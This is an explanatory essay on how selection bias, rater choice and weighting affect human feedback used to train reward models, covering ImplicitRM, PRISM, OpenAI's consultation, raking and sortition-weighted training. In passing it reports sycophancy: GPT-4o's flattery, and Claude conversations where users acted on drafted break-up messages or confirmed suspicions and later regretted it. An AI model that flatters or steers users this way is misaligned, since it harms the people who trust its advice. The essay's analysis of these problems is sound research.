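### When selection bias changes the reward

A developer who wants to know how many users are satisfied needs the right average. Training mostly compares answers to the same prompt, and some selection bias cancels in that comparison. Taking logarithms of the odds of a thumbs up gives

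log-odds among votes = log-odds among all users − ln κ

If κ is the same for every answer, it lowers all the rewards by the same amount. Suppose message A, the sympathetic one about the lost job, satisfies 80% of users and the breezy message B satisfies 60%. With κ at 10 for both, their approval rates among voters fall to 29% and 13%. Both figures are far too low, but A still leads B by the same gap in log-odds.

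The order can change if κ differs between answers. If κ is 10 for A but 2 for B, the approval rates become 29% and 43%, and a reward model trained on the votes would score B higher. This could easily happen, because a user who finds A too heavy notices at once and clicks thumbs down, while one who is happy with B may discover the problem only after sending it to the friend and closing the chat window.

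*Who's in Charge?* contains some evidence of this pattern. It examines conversations in which Claude could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a suspicion about a partner or writing a complete script for a break-up. Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval was well below average when users had acted on the advice and showed signs of regretting it. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and came back to say things like "it wasn't me".

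Only people who return to the same conversation can record their regret, so most regret probably goes unrecorded, while all the earlier approval is counted. The study can't separate this effect from a real preference for such answers, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The thumbs ratings behind GPT-4o's sycophancy could have had this bias too, in addition to reflecting users' liking for flattery.

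### Silent signals such as copying

Clicks on a thumbs-down button at least identify some unhappy users. Copying an answer has no negative counterpart, because a user who doesn't copy may have disliked the answer or simply had no use for a copy. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, propose a method called ImplicitRM for training reward models on such signals. It treats a copy as the product of two hidden facts:

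copied = liked × acted

Each factor is 1 or 0. "Acted" is 1 if the user was in a position to copy a good answer and would have done so. The two factors divide interactions into four groups, and the user copies the answer in only one of them.

| | Would act | Wouldn't act |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the answer | Copied | Not copied |
| Disliked the answer | Not copied | Not copied |

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model. One estimates the probability ŷ that the user liked the answer, and the other the probability t̂ that the user would act. If the user didn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it anyway is

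w = ŷ × (1 − t̂) / (1 − ŷ × t̂)

Suppose ŷ is 0.6. For a factual question, where people usually copy answers they like, t̂ might be 0.9. If the user doesn't copy the answer, the probability that they liked it then falls from 60% to 13%. In a casual conversation, where people rarely copy anything, t̂ might be 0.1, and the probability falls only to 57%.

Training repeats three steps:

1. Use the current ŷ and t̂ to calculate w for each answer that the user didn't copy. For copied answers, set w to 1.
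2. Hold w fixed and adjust the first network to reduce the loss −[w × log ŷ + (1 − w) × log(1 − ŷ)]. An uncopied answer therefore counts partly as liked and partly as disliked.
3. Adjust the second network in the same way, using the probability that the user would have acted.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated copies of three datasets with known labels. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model's predictions explained.

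| Dataset | Treating every uncopied answer as disliked | Best of the other methods | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from no longer treating silence as dislike, a mistake that several older methods also avoid. ImplicitRM also did better when its rewards were used to train a policy. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on them answered 88% of the prompts in one safety test safely, compared with 84% for the best alternative and 77% when silence counted as dislike.

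Wang and colleagues also prove that their training loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they could see everyone's true preferences. The proof requires the estimated probabilities of the four groups to be correct, and copy data alone can't ensure that they are. If users copy an answer 30% of the time, perhaps 60% like it and half of those copy it, or 30% like it and all of them copy it. Swapping ŷ and t̂ leaves the predicted number of copies unchanged. As with the 28 votes, choosing between the explanations requires other information.

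The derivation also assumes that, for a given prompt and answer, whether a user acts is unrelated to whether they like the answer. The experiments break this assumption, because the simulated users were more likely to act on answers they liked. ImplicitRM did well anyway, but the simulation was easier than real use in another way. According to the appendix, the chance of acting depended only on whether the user liked the answer, and the researchers then added or removed copies at random to reach a chosen rate. Liked answers to factual questions and liked replies in casual conversation were therefore equally likely to be copied, although the difference in how likely users are to copy them is the main reason for using the method.

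The safety results need particular care because the simulated users "liked" answers that annotators had labelled as less harmful. A real user who asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions is more likely to copy them if they work, so real feedback could favour more harmful answers.

Neither ImplicitRM nor the method by Morandi and Viswanathan has been tested on the real selection bias it is meant to correct, because in both studies the researchers wrote the rules that decided who responded. A convincing test would collect real votes or records of users copying answers, then ask a random sample of the users who did neither what they thought.

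### Selection by developers

Users can only judge what developers show them. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally presents two answers and asks the user to pick one, and only those prompts produce comparisons. Developers also decide which models write the answers, how often each topic comes up, and which judgements to discard.

When developers choose which interactions get rated, they can know each one's exact probability of selection. If a developer sends raters a random 10% of coding interactions and a random 2% of recipes, the correct weights are 10 and 50. This works only if the developer records the percentages and gives every kind of interaction some chance of selection. Nam and colleagues included only people who had made more than ten requests, so no weighting of their data could recover the views of people who gave up after trying the assistant twice. Random selection may also lose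 little, since Ye and Benton found no benefit from picking more informative answers for experts to judge.

Bias from discarding judgements is harder to correct. Cai and Li propose a filter that drops users who too rarely pick the stronger model's answers, which also removes those users' prompts. If the weaker model is just as good at, say, comforting messages, users who mostly ask for them will pick the stronger model less often and are more likely to be dropped, so that topic will shrink in the training data. Cai and Li suggest estimating how often attentive users should pick the stronger model by having engineers or language experts label a few tens of examples. These specialists' preferences then help decide which users count as attentive.

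Developers may also drop contested items because they regard disagreement as noise. Suppose three raters judge each pair of answers and the developer keeps only the pairs on which all three agree. If 95% of people prefer the first answer, the developer keeps the pair 86% of the time. If 60% prefer it, all three raters choose the first answer 21.6% of the time and the second 6.4% of the time, so the developer keeps the pair only 28% of the time.

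Keeping only pairs on which all three raters agree makes contested pairs rarer in the training data, and those that remain look more one-sided than they are. When raters prefer the first answer 60–40, it wins 77% of the pairs that pass this filter. Requiring three raters to agree cubes the odds, so the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model triples, from 0.41 to 1.22. Keeping every vote, including those on pairs that split the raters, avoids this distortion.

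## Whom the raters should represent

Whether a pool of raters is biased depends on the population it is meant to represent. A hundred doctors may be an excellent sample of doctors but a badly skewed sample of the public. A developer therefore needs to name a target population before calling a pool representative. That population could be the developer's own staff, experts, the product's current users, a country's adults, or everyone the product affects. The last group includes people who never see a feedback button, such as the friend who receives the comforting message.

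The choice of target population can change the results noticeably. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. Pollsters usually correct such a sample by post-stratification, which reweights groups to match their shares of the target population. In the US, that population is usually all adults. Zou argues that weighting AI users to match all adults would add bias. AI use rises with education and falls with age, so the weights would push the sample towards the profile of people who don't use AI. Zou instead estimated the age and education of AI users by multiplying census counts by published rates of AI use, and weighted the sample to match.

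| Weighted to match | Mainly use ChatGPT | Mainly use Gemini | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw sample) | 59.6% | 24.6% | 1,999 |
| AI users | 58.2% | 25.4% | about 1,800 |
| All adults | 52.0% | 30.5% | about 620 |

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted people who would give an equally precise estimate. Weighting the sample to represent all adults cuts its effective size by two-thirds, because a few older and less educated users get large weights. This weighting also favours Gemini, whose users are older on average.

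Weighting responses to represent all adults would make sense if the survey had sampled from all adults. In a sample of users, a 70-year-old who likes ChatGPT would get extra weight to represent 70-year-olds who have never used it, and there is no reason to think their views match. A developer who wants the views of non-users has to survey them.

### Three jobs a rater could have

Whom the raters should represent depends on why their judgements should count. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three answers in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, called extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers often mix them without noticing.

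Under extension, raters do work the designers have no time for, so they should answer as the designers would. Ouyang and colleagues built InstructGPT this way. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and when hiring raters they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off. Bias then means any departure from the designers' view, and the designers can overrule a rater whenever they disagree. Coyne thinks complaints about a narrow pool of raters are misplaced here, since people who judge as the designers do will often resemble them.

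When ratings are treated as evidence, raters are assumed to know something that the designers don't, perhaps a fact such as whether a dose is safe. Bias then means systematic error, and raters' expertise matters more than how closely they match the population. Adding more raters also helps under the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters err independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority of 11 is right 92% of the time. But if a confident tone misleads them and each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time. Diversity is a means to accuracy, because people exposed to a harm may recognise it when nobody else does.

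Raters' judgments can also be evidence of what a community thinks, for example about whether a word is offensive. When they are used this way, the pool of raters should mirror the community, and any mismatch between the two is bias. Disagreement among the raters is part of the finding, so agreement is a poor check on quality.

If raters are treated as an authority, their decision counts because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single hired rater lacks this authority, but a group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their decision. Bias then means that some people had less say than they were due, or that the developer steered the result. Representation would matter for fairness even if a narrower pool reached the same verdicts.

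One objection is that raters work for the developer, who writes the questions and can end the contract. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then leave them alone. That shows such an arrangement is possible, but independent agencies usually have legal protection, which a panel of raters lacks. In jury learning, one of Coyne's own examples of authority, the practitioner decides which groups sit on the "jury" and in what proportions, and so keeps much of the authority.

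A developer who wants to know the community's standards but drops raters who disagree with the staff will learn mostly about the staff. If the instructions are vague and ask only whether an answer is "harmless", some raters will apply company policy, others their own values and others their guess at public opinion, and the reward model will learn a blend of all three. Coyne also warns about developers who present their own choices as the public's, which shifts responsibility for any harm onto people who had no real control.

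### A dose, an election and a tone of voice

Coyne applies the models to particular kinds of answer. Whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine is a question of fact, so the raters' judgments serve as evidence. Twenty pharmacists are more useful here than a thousand randomly chosen adults, even if those adults closely match the census. But a medical answer usually includes more than a dose. How prominently it should mention a rare side effect depends partly on what patients want to know, and pharmacists are not the obvious experts on that.

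The political example is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. The winner is a matter of fact, but Coyne assigns this question to authority because a refusal affects democratic debate and the public should have a say in it. I find this the least settled of the cases. A representative panel might vote for the model to name the wrong winner, and a fair procedure wouldn't make that answer true. Coyne says that raters' discretion has limits, so it would probably work best to let the public decide whether the model engages with the topic and to base any answer on the evidence. Which public should decide is also unsettled, since people in many countries will read the answer.

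For house style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, Coyne recommends extension. No tone is objectively correct, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Designers may also want evidence of what customers like. But style and substance can overlap. The sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o update looked partly like a matter of personality, but it could affect what users did, so the company's taste no longer seems enough to justify it.

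One answer can raise all three kinds of question, so Coyne recommends judging them separately, with different raters and instructions for each. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give accuracy, offence and tone when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this and suggests asking whether that decision, too, should rest on extension, evidence or authority, but this raises the same problem again without solving it.

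### Diverse and representative pools

A diverse pool of raters contains many kinds of people, while a representative one contains them in roughly the same proportions as the target population. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include about two of its members, and 13% of such samples will include none. A sample like this is good enough for estimating average opinion, but it has too few members of the group to find out which answers harm them. A developer could recruit 20 members instead, which makes the pool more diverse but less representative, and then give them less weight in any average.

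In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tried to achieve both representation and diversity. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, through the online panel Prolific. For representation, they sought samples of at least 300 in the UK and the US that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender. For diversity, they ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere, with quotas that gave each region of the world a similar share, because the panel's members are mostly European and North American. Because the dataset combines these two kinds of sample, an average over all 1,500 people doesn't represent any actual population.

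Participants first described their values and background. They then chose subjects for about six conversations: two on anything, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, in about 50 words or fewer. Participants scored the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. This produced 68,371 scored answers, each linked to its scorer's profile.

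People's backgrounds had some effect on what they talked about. Older people brought up elections and travel more often, and Americans asked about abortion more than people anywhere else. But most topics drew a mixture of people, and those who asked the same thing still liked different answers. Model rankings also varied with the raters. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this must be chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 gave noisy rankings. Rankings also depended on the type of conversation. The small open model Zephyr did well in controversial conversations and much less well in unguided ones, so balancing the raters without also balancing the prompts fixes only part of the problem.

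Kirk and colleagues tested what happens when one group chooses a model for everyone. They repeatedly drew panels from the US sample, picked the model that each panel rated highest, and checked how other people had rated it. Panels of 100 men tended to choose models that suited the whole sample less well than those chosen by representative panels. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white people chose models that the whole sample rated higher on average but that non-white people rated lower.

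No model came close to pleasing everyone. When Americans compared the most popular model with three others, they rated it highest 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

PRISM's participants were still crowdworkers who could write English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. Even the census-matched samples were somewhat skewed. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a larger dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. The answers they compared were deliberately generated to differ from one another. This variety matters because raters with different values can't reveal them by choosing between nearly identical answers.

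### OpenAI's public consultation

PRISM's participants had no say over any product. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a public consultation on the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Hitzig and colleagues later turned the consultation's criteria into rubrics. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the US. They had to be able to read English, but could explain their choices in their own language. They ranked answers to prompts that OpenAI had selected and gave their reasons, but didn't read the Spec.

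To compare those rankings with the Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model read it and rank the same answers accordingly. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Some of the agreement may come from the model's earlier training, which included data on human preferences, and not from the Spec.

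OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways:

1. In the automated version, a reasoning model studied the rankings and comments, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the participants.
2. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether people's written reasons supported, contradicted or didn't address each one.

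The researcher noticed things the automated version missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that people would want the model to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But one person can't read everything as the number of participants grows.

OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to adopt, and the company never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what the participants had meant. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, OpenAI clarified that models may write political content on any subject for a broad audience. Many participants had also favoured allowing more political content tailored to particular groups, but OpenAI declined. A large share had supported allowing erotica for adults, which OpenAI postponed.

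OpenAI had reasons to hold back, since participants had judged single answers without considering what tailored persuasion might do across millions of conversations. But in Coyne's terms, the public supplied evidence while OpenAI kept the authority. This limits how much legitimacy the exercise can give the result, although OpenAI avoids the misattribution Coyne warns about by saying openly that its internal review made the decisions. The company also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research.

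### Why a representative pool doesn't give a representative model

Suppose a developer recruits raters who perfectly represent the target population, and 60% of them prefer answer A to answer B. A's Bradley–Terry reward is then 0.41 higher than B's. A policy that only maximises reward will always give answer A, so the other 40% will never get the answer they prefer.

The usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy softens this only if it is heavy. If the policy starts out equally likely to give either answer, a penalty weight of 0.1 leads to A about 98% of the time. With a weight of 1, the policy would answer A 60% of the time, matching the population. But a user would get the answer they prefer only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with 60% if the model always answered A. Copying the population's proportions is therefore not obviously better, although it would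 spread the failures more evenly among users.

With more than two answers, the majority may not get its way either. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a rater's choice but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is. They proved that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, Bradley–Terry rewards put answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count:

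Borda count of a = average, over the possible answers b, of P(a rater prefers a to b)

In this invented example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although most people prefer A. Without C in the data, A would win, so the developer can change the outcome by choosing which answers to compare. Raters can also gain by lying. If the 60% pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive to lie is a well-known weakness of the Borda count.

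Votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to American colleges. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose 1 point when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% each gain 10. Users gain 1.2 points on average, but mentioning the grant loses the vote by 80 to 20 and gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out.

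Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit, even with unlimited data. The order learned from comparisons matches the order of average benefit when the hidden differences are random noise, independent and similarly distributed for every answer. The two can differ when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Ratings could in principle record that intensity, but only if a 9 from one person means the same as a 9 from another. Giving intensity full weight is also risky, because it favours whoever holds the most extreme views.

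### Alternatives to a single average

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest that the reward model predict a range of rewards for each answer. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and

P(A beats B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A large σ marks an answer that people, or different sets of instructions, judge differently. They tested this on Anthropic data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one, without telling the reward model which was which. The share of variation in reward that the model could attribute to the answers themselves was 89% for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The method had detected the conflict without any labels.

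The developer can then be cautious and score each answer near the bottom of its range. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. A model that predicted a range and scored answers by the lowest 1% of that range did so 13% of the time, and accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Caution works well when raters disagree about safety. On contested subjects, it could push a model towards bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes. It may also fail to keep the Pell Grant in the model's answers. If hearing about the grant counts as a gain for poorer students, the worst outcome of mentioning it is a bored rich student, so the cautious choice is to leave it out. If not hearing about it counts as a loss, the cautious choice is to mention it. Comparisons show only the difference between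 the two answers for each student, so they fit both descriptions.

Another approach is to protect whichever group does worst. Coyne cites a method by Ramesh and colleagues (2024) that gives priority in training to the groups with the largest accumulated losses. In a hypothetical case, one group, 60% of the population, rates answer A at 8 and B at 5, and a second group, the other 40%, rates A at 2 and B at 6. A has the higher average, 5.6 against 5.4. But this approach picks B, because its lowest group score is 5 and A's is 2. The developer has to decide which groups count and find out who belongs to them, and anyone whose disadvantage isn't captured by those groups gets no protection. The scores must also be comparable between groups, or a group that merely rates strictly will look badly served. A very small group could also determine the answer for everyone else.

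Personalisation avoids the vote by giving each user the answer that suits them. PRISM's profiles make it possible to train personalised models, and this seems the best solution for recipes or tone. But Kirk and colleagues point out that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or with those of others. A model fitted to someone who enjoys agreement would flatter them, and one fitted to someone who wants targeted propaganda would affect people who never used it. Personalisation also requires the developer to keep information about each user, and more than 80% of the people in Zou's survey were already concerned about how companies use their conversations.

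A new user has no history to personalise from, and many people never change their settings. OpenAI accepts that no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but notes that defaults are powerful and suggests there could eventually be several, each reflecting different values. The developer would still have to choose whose judgements shape each default.

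## Sampling and weighting raters to match a population

A developer can match feedback to a target population through the choice of raters to recruit or by weighting their judgements. Recruiting well is the better safeguard, because weighting can't add the views of people missing from the pool.

### Recruiting the raters

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection above zero. Few developers manage this. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (Arletti, Tanturri and Paccagnella, 2025) cites a cost of $192 for a face-to-face interview, compared with $10 for one from an online convenience sample. Many people also refuse to take part. The European Social Survey's response rate fell from 60% in 2004 to 40% in 2024, which leaves more room for selection bias. Most hired raters come from opt-in panels, which people choose to join, so nobody knows each person's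 chance of being in the pool.

Even in a perfect random sample, the share of each group varies by chance. If half the population is 40 or over, a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 40 and 60 people of that age. Stratified sampling removes this variation by dividing the population into groups, called strata, and drawing a set number of people at random from each, in this case 50 from each age group. The strata should be groups that tend to answer differently from one another. *PLURAL* (2026), which generates preference data from a large international values survey, chose its strata by measuring how much of the variation in people's answers each trait explained, while keeping the number of groups manageable. It used combinations of sex, age and education within each country.

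The strata don't have to be sampled in proportion to the population. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK to compare 28 models, and collected roughly equal numbers of comparisons from each of 22 demographic groups. They then used census figures to keep the small groups from having too much influence on the overall ranking.

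Opt-in panels usually rely on quotas. The developer sets a number of places for each category and accepts volunteers until they are full. Quotas can cover several traits at once, so a 40-person panel might need 19 to 21 women as well as set numbers of graduates and pensioners. But quotas don't control who volunteers within each category, so the older people who join an online panel may be much keener on technology than others their age.

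### Giving each rater an equal say

A balanced pool can still produce unbalanced data if some raters do far more work than others. Suppose 95 raters each judge 20 pairs of answers and another five each judge 500. Those five are 5% of the raters but supply 57% of the judgements.

Capping everyone at 50 judgements would reduce their share to 12%. The developer can also keep all the data and average each rater's loss before combining raters. If rater i judged N_i pairs, then

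L_i = (1/N_i) × (sum of the losses on rater i's pairs)

and the training loss is the plain average of L_i over all raters. Each enthusiast now counts for 1%, like everyone else. The drawback is that a single judgement from someone who made only two has 250 times the weight of one from someone who made 500, so a careless click from an occasional rater matters more. A cap discards data but doesn't inflate anyone's clicks.

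### The post-stratification weight

When the pool doesn't match the population, the developer can give some raters more weight. Let S be a group's share of the raters and P its share of the population. If everyone in the group gets weight w, and the weights of all raters average 1, the group's share of the total weight is S × w. Setting this equal to P gives

w = P / S

Suppose 80 of 100 raters are under 40 and 20 are older, while the population is half and half. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and each older rater gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. If 70% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer answer A to answer B, then

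raw support for A = 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%

weighted support for A = 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

In Bradley–Terry terms, A's lead in reward falls from 0.49 to zero.

The price is precision, since half of the estimate now depends on 20 people. A formula by the statistician Leslie Kish gives the approximate effective sample size:

n_eff = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25, so n_eff is 100²/156.25 = 64. Recruiting 50 from each age group would have avoided the loss.

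### Raking

Post-stratification on several traits requires the population share of every combination of those traits, such as older people without a degree. Developers may know only the separate totals for age and education. Some combinations may also have no raters, and Song and Hong (2026) explain in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that post-stratification can't be applied to a group that exists in the population but not in the data.

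Raking needs only the separate totals for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match the totals for one trait, then the next, and repeats until all the totals match. Suppose half the population is under 40 and 40% has a degree. The table shows the total weight of each group at each stage.

| Group | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | After repeating both | Weight per rater |
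|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40, degree | 50 | 31.3 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 0.46 |
| Under 40, no degree | 30 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 27.0 | 0.90 |
| 40 or over, degree | 10 | 25.0 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 1.70 |
| 40 or over, no degree | 10 | 25.0 | 34.3 | 33.0 | 3.30 |

Matching education lowers the younger group's total to 47.9, so the procedure has to match age again. After a few rounds, both sets of totals match their targets. The effective sample size is now about 58.

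Raking matches the population's separate totals for age and education, but it takes the relationship between the two from the raters. If older people without a degree actually make up 40% of the population, raking still gives them 33%, because the error doesn't show up in the separate totals.

### Weights in training

The most direct way to use the weights is to multiply each rater's loss:

training loss = (sum of w_i × L_i) / (sum of w_i)

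In the first example, a judgement from an older rater then moves the parameters four times as far as one from a younger rater who gave the same number of judgements.

The alternative is to copy records. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) calculate post-stratification weights, multiply them all by a constant, and round them to whole numbers of copies. Weights of 0.625 and 2.5 become 1 and 4, so each older rater's judgements appear four times. Without the constant, the weight of 0.46 in the raking example would round to zero, removing half the raters. Copying works with any training program but adds no information, so the 160 records in the enlarged dataset still have an effective size of 64.

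Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets that people had already labelled as offensive or not. They simulated a population split equally between two types of annotator. Type A was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original annotators to call a tweet offensive, and type B was more likely by the same margin. They then trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on four versions of the data.

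| Dataset | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Corrected with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They measured calibration, meaning how close the model's predicted probability came to the share of the original annotators who found a tweet offensive. With unbalanced data, calibration got worse as the two types moved further apart. With the corrected data, it stayed close to the result for representative data.

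The accuracy of the yes-or-no labels hardly differed between the datasets, which makes sense because a shift in probability often leaves the label unchanged. If type A calls a tweet offensive 60% of the time, type B always does, and the two are equally common, the true rate is 80%. Six labels from type A and three from type B give 73% on average, so the tweet counts as "offensive" either way. But the shift matters for a reward model, because the reward gap depends on the probability. A developer who checked only how often the model picked the majority's answer could miss the bias.

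The results for hate speech were weaker. Only 16.7% of those labels were positive, and PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy. It looked more promising on the tweets that annotators disagreed about, but there were only 360 of those. The simulation also favoured the method, because the groups differed only in annotator type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the traits used are related to the judgements.

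### Drawing a panel by lot

Citizens' assemblies face a similar problem. Organisers invite thousands of people at random, but those who volunteer are more educated than the population as a whole, so the organisers draw a panel from them by lot under quotas, a method called sortition. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) applies sortition to raters and calls the result Democratic Preference Optimization.

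The lottery comes from *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns probabilities to whole panels that each meet the quotas. It maximizes the lowest chance of selection among the volunteers, then the second-lowest, and so on. In nine of the ten real assemblies studied, an earlier algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. With LEXIMIN, the volunteer least likely to be selected had between 26% and 65% of the chance that an equal draw would have given.

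Volunteers still can't all have the same chance of being chosen. If a 20-person panel needs ten people from each of two age groups and the pool has 80 younger and 20 older volunteers, each younger volunteer has a 12.5% chance and each older one has a 50% chance. People from under-represented groups are more likely to be chosen because the panel needs a larger share of them than the pool contains.

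Sana and colleagues used the raters in PRISM, a collection of scored chatbot conversations, to form a panel representing American adults. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, and allowed each category to be up to 10% above or below its target. A category with 20% of the population could therefore make up between 18% and 22% of the panel. They set no quotas for "other" and "prefer not to say". The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members, out of 1,394 available raters.

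### One panel, or a weight for everyone

The researchers offer two ways to train. The Hard Panel version draws one panel and trains only on its members' judgements. With S as the panel and k as its size, the loss is

hard loss = (1/k) × (sum of L_i over the raters in S)

The Soft Panel version keeps everyone and weights each rater by π_i, their chance of being selected:

soft loss = (1/k) × (sum of π_i × L_i over all raters)

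The hard loss equals the soft loss on average. Rater i contributes L_i/k to the hard loss when selected and nothing otherwise. Rater i is selected with probability π_i, so the average contribution is π_i × L_i/k, which is the rater's term in the soft loss. Every panel has k members, so the selection probabilities add up to k, and the soft loss is a weighted average whose weights, π_i/k, add up to 1.

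For example, suppose a lottery picks raters 1 and 3 half the time, and raters 2 and 3 the other half. Raters 1, 2 and 3 then have a 0.5, 0.5 and 1 chance of being picked. Averaging the two possible hard losses gives (0.5 L_1 + 0.5 L_2 + L_3)/2, which equals the soft loss.

We multiply by π, whereas inverse-propensity weighting divides by the propensity, because the two probabilities describe different events. A propensity is the chance that someone in the population joined the pool, while π is the chance that someone already in the pool is selected for a corrected panel. Suppose the 80 younger and 20 older raters came from 1,000 people in each age group.

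| | Younger rater | Older rater |
|---|---|---|
| Post-stratification weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Chance of a seat on the 20-person panel | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance of having joined the pool | 8% | 2% |
| Inverse of that chance | 12.5 | 50 |

The seat probabilities, the inverse propensities and the post-stratification weights all make an older rater count four times as much as a younger one. Dividing by the seat probabilities would instead make an older rater count a quarter as much, and reduce the older group to about 6% of the total weight.

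With seven overlapping quotas, a rater's chance of selection, π, no longer equals a simple ratio of shares. But since every panel meets the quotas, the weighted pool meets them too. The average chance in PRISM was about 10%, and nobody's chance can exceed 100%, so no rater could count for more than about ten times the average.

### Results on Llama models

Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which does not train a separate reward model. It treats the rise in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as that answer's reward, and puts the difference between two answers' rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. They counted even the smallest difference between a rater's scores for two answers as a preference.

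They compared five versions of each model: untrained, trained on all 57,750 pairs, Soft Panel, Hard Panel, and one trained on feedback from 230 raters in PRISM's representative American sample. They tested these versions against a 75-clause constitution for AI that about 1,000 Americans had helped write in an earlier project by proposing statements and voting on them. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, then ranked the five versions' answers to each question five times. The table shows how many of the other four answers each version beat on average, so the mean score across the five versions is 2.

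| Version | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's American sample | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| All raters, unweighted | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| Untrained | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

The models ranked in the same order at every size. At 8 billion parameters, the Hard Panel model beat the all-raters model in 61.8% of comparisons, and the Soft Panel model beat it in 52.0%.

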